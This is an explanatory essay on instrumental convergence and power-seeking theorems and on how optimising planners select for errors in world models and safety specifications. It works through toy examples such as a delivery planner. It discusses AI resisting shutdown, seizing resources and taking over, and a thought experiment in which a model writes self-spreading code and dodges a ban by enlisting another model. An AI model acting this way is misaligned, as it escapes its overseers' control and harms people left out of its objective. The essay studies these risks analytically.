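# Do Instrumental Incentives Steer AI Planners into Errors in Safety Specifications and World Models?

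## The argument in steps, and a delivery planner that illustrates it

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action before taking it. Planning programs route delivery vans, schedule factory work and choose chess moves. Their inner workings differ greatly, but each *planner* predicts the results of many candidate plans, scores them and proposes one, usually the one with the highest score. The rule it uses to score results is its *objective*, such as "make as many deliveries as possible" or "win the game".

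A plan can score well and still do harm, because an objective covers only what its designers put into it. People who use planners for small jobs check the plans themselves. This gets harder as plans grow longer and rest on knowledge the reader lacks, so some researchers propose having a machine do the checking, an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It adds three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, used to predict what a plan would do. A *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, or at least bounds, how far a plan satisfies the safety specification within the world model.

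A robot that carries pallets through a warehouse might have a world model that describes how quickly it stops under a given load. Its specification forbids contact with a person at more than walking pace. The verifier uses the stopping distances to prove that a proposed route cannot lead to such contact. The proof covers the warehouse as the model describes it. If the model has no term for wet floors, the proof stays valid, but the robot may still hit someone on a wet floor.

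Engineers test a model before they rely on it. The situations in which they have compared its predictions with reality make up its *checked range*. Outside that range, how often a gap such as the missing wet floor matters depends on how often plans run into it. Suppose the warehouse staff chose routes by habit, and one route in a thousand crossed a wet patch. The gap would then cause trouble at most about one time in a thousand. The distribution of plans that arise this way, without selection for a high score, is the *base distribution*. A planner that proposes the best-scoring route does not sample from the base distribution. If the wet route is the shortest, the planner may propose it every day, so the risk can't be estimated from the staff's good record.

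### Four premises

Critics of checked planning argue that wet floors of this kind are no accident, and that a capable planner will run into the flaws of its model and its specification far more often than chance would have it. The argument has four steps:

1. Most objectives score higher with more resources, more influence or more unusual effects on the world.
2. Plans that gain these things leave the checked range.
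3. The errors and omissions of the world model and the safety specification are commonest outside the checked range.
4. Selecting plans for a high score therefore selects for errors.

The conclusion is only that a selected plan meets errors more often than a plan from the base distribution would. It doesn't establish how much more often, or how bad the errors are.

The claim about resources has the longest history. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented it at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he calls drives, "unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of the accompanying talk, notes that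 the robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off or destroyed it, so plans that let this happen score very low by its own measure. Plans that gather space, time, energy and matter score high, because these help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later text on his website, adds the intermediate steps. The chess program needs computing power to run and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and it could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

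This is an *instrumental incentive*, a reason to seek something because it helps reach the objective and not for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the thesis that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

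Both authors argued from examples and had no way to count objectives, so at this stage "most" in the first premise rests on how hard it is to think of exceptions. Later theorems on power-seeking try to give it a firmer basis. One exception, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom also allowed that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot get them easily, cannot turn them into anything useful, or has rivals that have already taken what there is. His strongest statements concern a superintelligence with mature technology and no competitors, which is very different from a scheduling program.

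These texts give less support for the mention of unusual effects than for the mention of resources. The closest they come is near the end of Bostrom's paper, where he wrote that knowing an agent has a reason to gather resources does not let anyone predict the steps it will take, since it might find counterintuitive plans and even exploit physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. An objective with no term for familiarity gives familiar plans no advantage. If the planner searches a very large number of plans and only a few resemble what people have done before, the best plan is likely to be an unfamiliar one.

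That remark also bears on the second premise, that such plans leave the checked range. A plan that uses ten times more of something than anyone has used before is outside that range almost by definition, but a planner that rents one more server has gained a resource and stayed where the model is well tested. The premise therefore depends on how large the gain is compared with past practice, and on what people ask planners to do. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives a reason to expect large departures. Barnett and Gillen wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but they state that the views are their own. They consider projects on the scale of curing cancer. People have to specify such a task by its outcome, because nobody knows which sequence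 of actions leads there. The obstacles along the way are also unlike earlier ones. A planner that stayed among well-tested situations would be of little use on such a task.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from models that engineers fit to data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews the standard sources of error in machine learning. The most relevant here is that a finite sample never contains the whole range of situations a system will face. The fitted function is usually close to the best possible one on inputs like those in the sample, but it can fail badly on others, because a great many functions agree on the sample and disagree elsewhere. The paper's example is an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs and may fail when the insect is on an unfamiliar background, because it learned to treat foliage as part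 of what counts as an insect. Models built from physical laws hold up better, and engineers routinely use mechanics to predict the paths of spacecraft that nobody has flown before. Such models can still omit things, however. An omission is worse for a verifier than an inaccuracy, because a verifier can allow a margin for a quantity known to be uncertain but not for one missing from the model.

### How selection finds errors

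The argument depends most on its last step, from scores to errors, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose a planner compares twenty plans, all actually worth 10 points. Ten lie inside the checked range, and the model rates them correctly. Ten lie outside it, and the model overrates or underrates each by 5 points, with equal chance and independently of the others. Picking a plan at random would yield an overrated one a quarter of the time. A planner that picks the highest score gets an overrated plan unless the model underrates all ten plans outside the range, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The model's errors average out to zero, so the bias comes from choosing the highest score.

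Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the effect in general terms. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, which combines Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target) with the optimiser's curse (the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate). Optimising a stand-in for what people value picks out the places where the stand-in overestimates that value, even if it is accurate on average in any one neighbourhood.

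*Model exploitation* is choosing a plan because the world model wrongly rates it above others. The twenty plans show that this can happen without an instrumental incentive, since none of them gained any resources. Selection can therefore go wrong without the first premise, but the premise adds a push toward larger and more influential plans. If such plans really do score higher, the planner goes outside the checked range for almost any objective, even where the model's scores there are right. It then runs into whatever the safety specification fails to cover about such plans.

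The verifier changes this less than one might hope. It can err by rejecting a harmless plan or by passing a harmful one. Rejecting a harmless plan removes it from the candidates, and an opportunity is lost. A harmful plan that passes remains a candidate, and the planner proposes it if it scores well. So every verifier error left among the candidates is a harmful plan.

How much selection makes things worse depends on how the errors are distributed. Maier and colleagues summarise mathematical results on this by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. *M* is the measured score, *G* is the true value and ξ = *M* − *G* is the discrepancy. Selection keeps only the top fraction α of candidates by measured score, and becomes harder as α shrinks towards zero. In the distributions studied, the outcome depends on the tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme values of *G* are more common than extreme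 values of ξ, a high score still mostly reflects high value and selection remains useful. As the tail of ξ grows heavier relative to that of *G*, the correlation between score and value among the selected candidates falls to zero and further selection achieves nothing. In still worse cases the correlation turns negative, and the expected true value declines as selection gets harder, sometimes without limit.

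Barnett and Gillen draw a similar distinction without the statistics. Optimising an objective does little harm if its error stays within a fixed bound everywhere. It is dangerous if the error is large in some parts of the space of actions or outcomes, for instance because the objective omits one or two dimensions, so that the optimum falls in a bad region.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* comes closest to making the whole argument. It combines the mismatch between objective and intention, Goodhart's law under strong optimisation, and instrumental convergence, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Its support for the four premises is limited, first because it concerns training, where optimisation selects among models, and doesn't discuss a verifier that checks plans one by one. Second, its claim that the worst regime is a plausible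 default rests on the judgement that a thin tail is unlikely because the discrepancy can grow along many dimensions that the measured score leaves free. The paper also argues that nobody can determine the regime in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a good reason for caution, but it weakens confidence that the regime is bad as much as confidence that it is benign. The paper also cites philosophers who dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable.

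### No ill will in the planner

The four premises concern which plans score highest when a procedure ranks them, and that procedure can be as simple as a sorting routine. It doesn't need to want anything or be hostile. Omohundro's language can suggest otherwise, because his talk describes systems that "want" things, resist their operators and behave like sociopaths obsessed with chess. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He noted that people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

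The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the point through a story about a language model that ought to be harmless. The model predicts text, keeps no memory between uses, has no goals of its own and does the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that prompts the model itself for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code. The user reads the program, sees what it would do and doesn't run it.

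The essay continues that if the user had run the program, it might have crashed, placed some annoying orders, or begun to improve itself and spread across the machines it could reach. Nothing in the model aimed at that. The program was a good answer to the question, and a system that is good at finding answers can find answers of that sort. The essay is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how often real models do such things. It also leaves room for checking, since in the story a person prevented harm by reading the program. But it does show that "the system has no motives" fails as a reply to the argument about selection.

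In the essay's second attempt at prevention, the user forbids the model to call itself, and the model's new answer is to get a different model and give it the same instructions. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern more generally. If a scoring rule ranks some plan first and the designers add a penalty meant to exclude it, the new winner may be the most similar plan that does not trigger the penalty. Barnett and Gillen give an example involving safety rules. Designers want an AI to have very little effect on the world outside its laboratory, but the rule it ends up with covers only physical substances made there, so it can still send radio signals to computers outside. The AI can take this route because the other is closed, without seeing it as a loophole.

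### A constructed case: the delivery planner

This constructed example is simple enough to work by hand. A depot has 20 trucks for sending medical parcels to a town, with one parcel per truck. Each truck arrives with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The planner's only decision is the number of trucks to send, *r*.

The engineers tested the world model with fleets of up to four trucks, and its predictions were correct. Larger fleets congest the only road, slightly with five trucks and severely with twenty. The model has no term for congestion, and the tests could not have revealed this omission because four trucks leave the road clear. The safety specification says that no plan may delay an ambulance. In the model, trucks never slow other traffic, so the predicted delay is zero for any fleet, and the verifier passes every plan from *r* = 0 to *r* = 20 with a valid proof.

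Everything now depends on the objective.

| Objective | Score for *r* trucks | Fleet chosen | Inside the checked range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deliveries | 0.5*r* | 20 | No |
| At least one delivery | 1 − 0.5^*r* | 20 | No |
| Fewest trucks that give a 90% chance of a delivery | stops at the threshold | 4 | Yes |
| The same with a 95% threshold | stops at the threshold | 5 | No |
| At least one delivery, minus 0.05 per truck | 1 − 0.5^*r* − 0.05*r* | 4 | Yes |
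| The same with a cost of 0.03 per truck | 1 − 0.5^*r* − 0.03*r* | 5 | No |

In the plain case, the planner's score is the expected number of deliveries. Each truck adds half an expected delivery, so the planner sends all 20, for a score of 10. The depot's dispatchers, who make up the base distribution, have never sent more than four trucks, and the missing congestion term has never caused a problem.

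The planner still sends all 20 trucks when its objective is "at least one delivery", which looks much more modest. This is a *bounded objective*, meaning one whose score cannot rise above a fixed maximum, or one that counts results only within a limited time or area. Here the score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Four trucks already give 93.75% and ten give 99.9%, but each extra truck raises the score slightly, and nothing in the objective counts against sending it. The twentieth adds a little less than one in a million to the chance of success, which is enough for the planner to send it. Rounding the scores does not solve the problem, because to three decimal places every fleet from 11 to 20 trucks scores 1.000, and the choice among them depends on whatever rule breaks ties.

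Bostrom described a similar case in a footnote. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep spending resources on checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent will keep testing and gathering resources if using them carries no penalty for the agent and no alternative scores higher. In his account, limiting a goal in space has the same weakness. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences for the planet or computers to work out how best to use the planet's resources.

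The other two objectives do limit the number of trucks, for different reasons. Under "the fewest trucks that give a 90% chance", three trucks give 87.5% and four give 93.75%, so the planner stops at four, because the objective ranks plans with more trucks than necessary lower. A threshold of 95% requires five trucks, which puts the plan outside the checked range. A threshold of 99% requires seven, and 99.9% requires ten. Someone sending insulin might well ask for 99.9%, for reasons unrelated to roads.

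Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each truck can limit how many the planner sends. The *r*-th truck raises the chance of at least one delivery by 0.5^*r*, so sending it raises the score only if that gain exceeds the penalty. The fourth truck adds 0.0625 and the fifth adds 0.03125. With a penalty of 0.05, the planner stops at four trucks, which score 0.7375 compared with 0.71875 for five. With a penalty of 0.03, it also sends the fifth truck, which raises the score from 0.8175 to 0.81875. The penalty limits the number of trucks here because each truck adds less than the one before. If the objective instead counts deliveries, each truck still adds 0.45 after a penalty of 0.05, so the planner sends all 20. Capping the score therefore doesn't by itself remove the incentive to use more resources, and a penalty alone may not either. A cap combined with a stopping rule or a large enough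 penalty can remove it, depending on the numbers.

The designer doesn't know the cost or threshold at which trucks begin to block ambulances. They would set the cost from fuel and wages, or the threshold from the patients' needs. Neither is related to the point where blocking begins, so the ambulances get through at a cost of 0.05 only by luck.

The planner does not exploit an error in its scores here, because 20 trucks do deliver the most parcels. The damage falls on something that the score leaves out and the specification fails to catch. It would become model exploitation if congestion also held up the trucks, so that each of the 20 arrived with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The model would still predict ten deliveries, but the true expectation would be two, the same as for four trucks on a clear road.

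Forbidding fleets larger than four works here because a single known number marks the edge of the checked range. But a world model of a city or a laboratory has many variables, and its builders may not know which ones they have failed to vary. A limit on trucks also doesn't cover vans. If the depot owns vans that cause the same congestion, the next-best plan is four trucks and a convoy of vans, which is again the nearest unblocked strategy. The limit also restricts the service, since a fleet of four can never offer more than 93.75%.

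That tradeoff is the core of Barnett and Gillen's answer to people who hope modest goals will make AI safe. They accept that an AI with easily satisfied goals might do no harm, so they limit their argument to AIs with ambitious goals. They then give two reasons to expect AIs to have such goals. First, developers have little control over the goals an AI acquires in training, and those goals probably have many components, some of them ambitious. This applies less to a planner whose designers write the objective down, as the depot's designers did. Second, large scientific projects are ambitious tasks in themselves, and in their view only a narrow band of goals is "safely bounded but still able to do hard tasks". This reason does apply to the depot, where the band runs up to a 93.75% chance of a delivery and the designers have no way to see where it ends.

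## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options and gaining resources

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that resources help with almost any goal, and an opponent could always answer with a counterexample. Since then, several researchers have tried to prove the claim. Their earliest theorems are about when a planner will take resources, while the later and better-known ones are about how many objectives favour keeping options open.

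### Taking resources from a region that the objective ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the world as a finite number of regions, each with a state. At every time step the planner picks an action for each region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and these resources can include energy, matter, machines and techniques. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or yield more. The objective is the sum of the scores given to each region's final state. The planner carries out whichever feasible plan has the highest total.

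Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that a planner may take resources from a region even if its objective gives that region the same score whatever happens there. They define a *cheap lunch* as a course of action within one region that gives back everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later produce more than that. If the extra resources allow a better plan elsewhere than the planner could carry out without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the ignored region. If they are of no use elsewhere, taking them doesn't lower the planner's score, so some optimal plans take them anyway. Another theorem shows that when the objective gives the region some weight, the planner still takes its resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's own score could fall.

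Their toy world consists of bits, each either 0, 1 or spoiled. The planner can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently spoils the bit, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. The objective counts the 1s, with a weight for each region. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and only the second, which is all 0s, has any weight. A planner that leaves the first region alone must burn two bits of the second to get the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a total of 2. If it burns all four bits of the first region, it can turn all four in the second into 1s and reach 4. Giving the first region some weight doesn't preserve it either, because the planner then burns that region's bits or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, any inhabitants of the first region who preferred the 0s lose them.

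The proofs assume that extra resources never hinder the planner and that regions affect each other only through the shared pool of resources. They also assume that the planner is not part of the world it acts on, knows exactly how every region will respond, and finds the best plan however much computation that takes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real algorithm can do this, and that their model is not suited to working out when a limited one would start to strip regions of resources. They expect the theorems to look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro's argument.

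Even so, the model is useful because it makes the conditions explicit. The planner must take the resources only if they let it score strictly higher than it could without them. The delivery planner meets that condition when it maximises the chance of at least one delivery, but not when it minimises the number of trucks needed for a 90% chance.

### Two paths and six orderings

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) analyses how many objectives favour keeping options open in a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function represents the objective by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects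 the highest total reward. In this total, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so a planner with γ near 1 is patient and one with γ near 0 considers little beyond its next step.

In the smallest interesting case, the left path leads to outcome A and the right path leads to a fork, where the planner chooses B or C. Only the final outcome earns a reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

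| A | B | C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Four of the six orderings favour the right path, and the same holds for any three distinct numbers. With *n* outcomes on the right and one on the left, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the *n* + 1 outcomes, so the share of orderings that favour the right path is *n*/(*n* + 1). That share is 90% when *n* is 9 and 99.9% when *n* is 999.

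Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to environments with loops, chance events and many steps. They start from any probability distribution over reward functions and permute which state gets which reward. Suppose one action opens up a part of the environment containing a relabelled copy of everything the planner could do after another action, and the planner can reach neither part by any other route. Then at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. The clearest application is shutdown, which the model represents as a state that leads only to itself. Most other parts of an environment contain a copy of that state and more.

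Their definition of power puts a number on this. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward that any policy could collect starting from there. The average runs over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the planner is already in *s* and has no control over that reward, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The result depends on the distribution, however. One that puts all the reward on shutdown makes shutdown the most powerful state, so Turner and colleagues claim only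 that their results hold for most permutations.

In the 2021 version, "most" meant at least half. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to a share that rises with the number of copies. In a small environment with three alternatives to shutdown, at least three-quarters of the permutations favour avoiding it. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once. They also replaced the requirement that the planner be optimal with the requirement that its decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that swapping the values of two outcomes can switch its choice. A planner that makes mistakes can have this property.

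Capping the score changes nothing in this example, because rewards of 1, 2 and 3 already have a maximum, but limiting the time horizon can remove the tendency to keep options open. If γ is 0, the planner compares only A with the fork itself, and each has the higher reward in half of the permutations of rewards across all states.

### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't draw reward functions at random from all possible ones, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit a system's training. A goal fits if everything the trained system does in the states it met during training is optimal under that goal. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin always stood at the end of the level during training, so rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level both fit. When experimenters put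 the coin elsewhere, the system ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

The theorem concerns a trained system in a new situation, where it can't return to any state it met in training and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. The rewards of states it didn't visit in training had no influence on its behaviour there, so swapping them gives another goal that fits that behaviour equally well. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5 and is the best choice, while another unvisited state, to which the system can keep returning, has a reward of 1. After a swap, shutdown gives 1 and the other state gives 5 on every visit. The system can enter shutdown only once, so it now does better to carry on. Each state that a sufficiently patient system can revisit often enough allows one such swap. With *n* of these states, every goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that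 favour avoiding it, so the share is again *n*/(*n* + 1).

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on relaxing them. They assume, among other things, that the system learns a goal at all and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the training rewards. The second assumption is harder to accept, because it makes the rewards of unvisited states unrelated to the rewards the system was trained on. CoinRun itself doesn't seem to fit this assumption, since the goal the system learned, though wrong, was a simple rule carried over from the levels it had seen.

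### Is a share of goals a probability?

These counts give a share of possible goals. Predicting a planner's behaviour requires the probability of the goals that designers or training produce, which can be very different. A designer who wants outcome A can give it the highest reward, and the planner will then take the left path every time, even though four of the six orderings favour the right.

The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in most detail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of permutations of the values that favour a crime, but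 it wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

A defender can answer that the share is a starting point, and that what we know about the designers has to move us away from it. Suppose there are 999 alternatives to A, and training makes A a hundred times as likely as any one of them to come out on top. A still wins only about 9% of the time (100 chances in 1,099). Thorstad's example avoids this problem because a decent person also rejects each new crime added to the list. The disagreement is therefore over whether training instils something general, such as an aversion to harm, or attaches value to outcomes one at a time. A written rule that counts deliveries, for example, contains no general aversion to anything. But when designers write the objective down, they don't need the share, because they can work out directly whether the rule favours extra resources.

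The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the two-path case, replacing A with, say, ten dream states would put ten of the twelve outcomes on the left, so 83% of the orderings would favour dreaming. If this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make systems harmless. If it is wrong, because a capable system would value all the dreams alike, then counting states was a mistake in the first place.

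The best available answer is that the objective determines which outcomes count as different. A planner that scores outcomes by the number of parcels gives every dream a score of zero, and a permutation that attaches a high reward to one dream describes an objective nobody would write. More trucks, however, do change the number of parcels. This answer preserves the claim that resources raise scores, but only by relying on a judgement about which objectives people write, which can't be derived from the theorem.

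Most of Thorstad's remaining criticism concerns the strength of the conclusion. He is testing whether AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which requires more than power being useful. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that patient optimal policies gather resources at the expense of others. These gaps are serious for an argument about catastrophe, but the first premise of the argument about checked planning is much weaker, since it requires only that plans with more resources score higher. A planner that proposes the top-scoring plan will propose gaining resources if doing so gives the highest score, and moral considerations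 restrain it only if someone has written them into the objective or the safety specification.

In the earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises similar objections to the region model. He observes that the designers set the weights, so they could give a large weight to the region where people live, and resources would flow into it. He also suggests bounding the score, making the planner risk-averse, or multiplying each action's score by an estimated probability that people would not judge it a catastrophe. Finally, he objects that such models describe a system wise enough to overpower humanity but not wise enough to see why it shouldn't.

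These suggestions vary in strength. In the world of bits, a large weight on a region makes the planner fill it with 1s, whatever the inhabitants prefer, so designers also have to specify the right goal for that region. Bounding the score is not enough, as the delivery example showed. The estimated probability could work if it were accurate, but the planner would select on it too, and would tend to choose plans for which it is too high. The complaint about foolishness is stronger against planners built from language models, which can recognise a monstrous instruction, than against a search procedure with a written scoring rule. Such a procedure might contain an excellent model of human morality and still rank plans by parcels delivered.

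In *Instrumental Divergence*, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and asks what standard decision theory implies. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more choices for later, but no general bias towards power. These biases can also conflict, since a plan that opens up many later choices may be less predictable. Asked online about one such case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

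One response is that resources are valuable for what they make possible later, so a model of a single decision is bound to miss their value. Gallow replied that his account of rationality is ordinary expected utility theory, and that anyone who objects to how he spreads probability over desires should name a better distribution. Nobody has yet supplied the distribution of objectives that people actually give to planners, which is the one that matters here. It might favour resources more than a random draw does, because people use planners to get things done, or less, because people who pay for resources such as trucks usually include their cost in the objective.

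Turner has since urged caution about the theorems himself. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to learned policies. He has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI systems might treat human override, extends his caution to the later theorems. It describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. This caution matters most for systems that get their goals from training. A program that searches through plans and ranks them by an explicit rule is much closer to the theorems' optimal policies, though it may search badly.

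### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep what is right in the theorems without their special assumptions about rewards and environments. He uses decision trees, in which a planner makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in a final outcome. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the planner can bring about. The planner's objective is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, and can include any pattern of preferences except valuing all outcomes equally.

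If one position offers every distribution that another offers and more, a random planner is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the planner is practically certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though he says the comparison is heavily idealised. He also notes that with finitely many outcomes every score has a maximum, so his results already hold for capped objectives.

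Real choices rarely have this form, because most involve gaining some possibilities and giving up others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random planners will choose. In a version of his construction with four outcomes, one option lets the planner rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. A planner that is content with everything except one bad outcome takes the first option, which gives it a score of 1 instead of 5/6. A planner that values only a single outcome takes the second, for a score of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the planner's objective.

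The difficulty largely disappears if the planner can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A planner that maximises expected score can't do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore requires that such power be attainable, that the alternative not already be very good, and that the planner not have to give up too much to gain power. In a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, he thinks the theorems may predict little. The delivery planner is far from meeting the condition, since no number of trucks would give it control of the town. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems are random or close to random.

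Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report on power-seeking AI is one of Thorstad's main targets, arrived at a similar condition in a 2025 essay and admitted that he had left the idea too vague before. He lists what has to be in place before an AI system seeks power in ways its makers did not intend:

- The system must plan, its behaviour must follow from its plans, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. Its search must also include plans for seizing power.
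- It must care about results in the world, over a period long enough both to gain the power and to use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if they would help.
- Seeking power must be the better choice overall, once the system has weighed everything it cares about.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet or nearly meet the first two conditions, because a useful assistant has to plan and care about results. He is less sure about the last. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how satisfied she is with her job. For a system that could take over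 the world easily and by many different routes, most considerations other than the usefulness of power matter little. It has little reason to fear failure and can choose a route it doesn't mind taking, so even a slight advantage from power would be enough to motivate a takeover.

Unlike Carlsmith's systems, a planner whose proposals go to a verifier needn't carry out its own plans, because people or other machines can do that. Penalties in its objective restrain it as scruples restrain the employee, and the verifier removes some options altogether. The argument about checked planning also doesn't depend on theft or takeover. It applies even to a plan that rents more servers with the company's money, provided the servers add more to the plan's score than the rent subtracts.

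### No room for a wrong model

The theorems do not establish whether plans that gain options and resources leave the range of situations engineers have checked. In the region model, the planner knows the regions exactly. In the Markov decision processes of Turner and colleagues, the optimal policy is optimal for the environment itself. Neither setting contains a separate world model that could be mistaken, or a record of which situations engineers have tested. In the two-path example, four of the six orderings would favour the right path even if engineers had already checked all three outcomes.

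Krakovna and Kramar's theorem involves unfamiliar states only because it assumes that the system starts in a state from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. The system never visited the shutdown state in training either, so avoiding shutdown takes it no further outside its training than accepting shutdown does.

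## Objectives that leave things out

When a planner gains resources, something else often loses them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's region model, the planner takes them from regions its objective ignores. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) found a similar effect for things that people care about but designers leave out of the objective.

In one model, the world is described by a list of numbers called attributes. Each measures something people care about, and more of it is always better. The true value of a state depends on all the attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and a shared resource limit keeps them from all being high at once. The objective includes only some of them, because designers can't list or measure everything. The planner changes the world step by step within the resource limit, and its score approaches the highest possible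 value, or keeps growing if there is none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

### Twelve units for four attributes

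In this constructed example, four attributes share 12 units of a resource. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts they hold, so each extra unit given to an attribute adds less than the one before. At the start, each attribute has 2 units and 4 units are unused. The objective adds up the square roots for only the first two attributes.

| Situation | Units for each attribute | Score | True value |
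|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Planner has used the spare units | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| Planner has drained the unmentioned attributes | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Minimum of 1 for both unmentioned attributes | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| Minimum of 1 for the third only | 5.5, 5.5, 1, 0 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| Best possible division | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |

While there are spare units, the score and the true value rise together. After that, the planner can raise its score only by taking units from the unmentioned third and fourth attributes. The score climbs from 4.00 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6.83 to 4.90, below its starting level. Most of the harm comes late, and the true value stays above its starting level until the unmentioned attributes are down to about 0.17 units each.

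As with the warehouse's wet floor, past experience may not reveal the gap. A random division of the 12 units, with all divisions equally likely, would give the fourth attribute less than a tenth of a unit about one time in forty, whereas the planner always gives it nothing.

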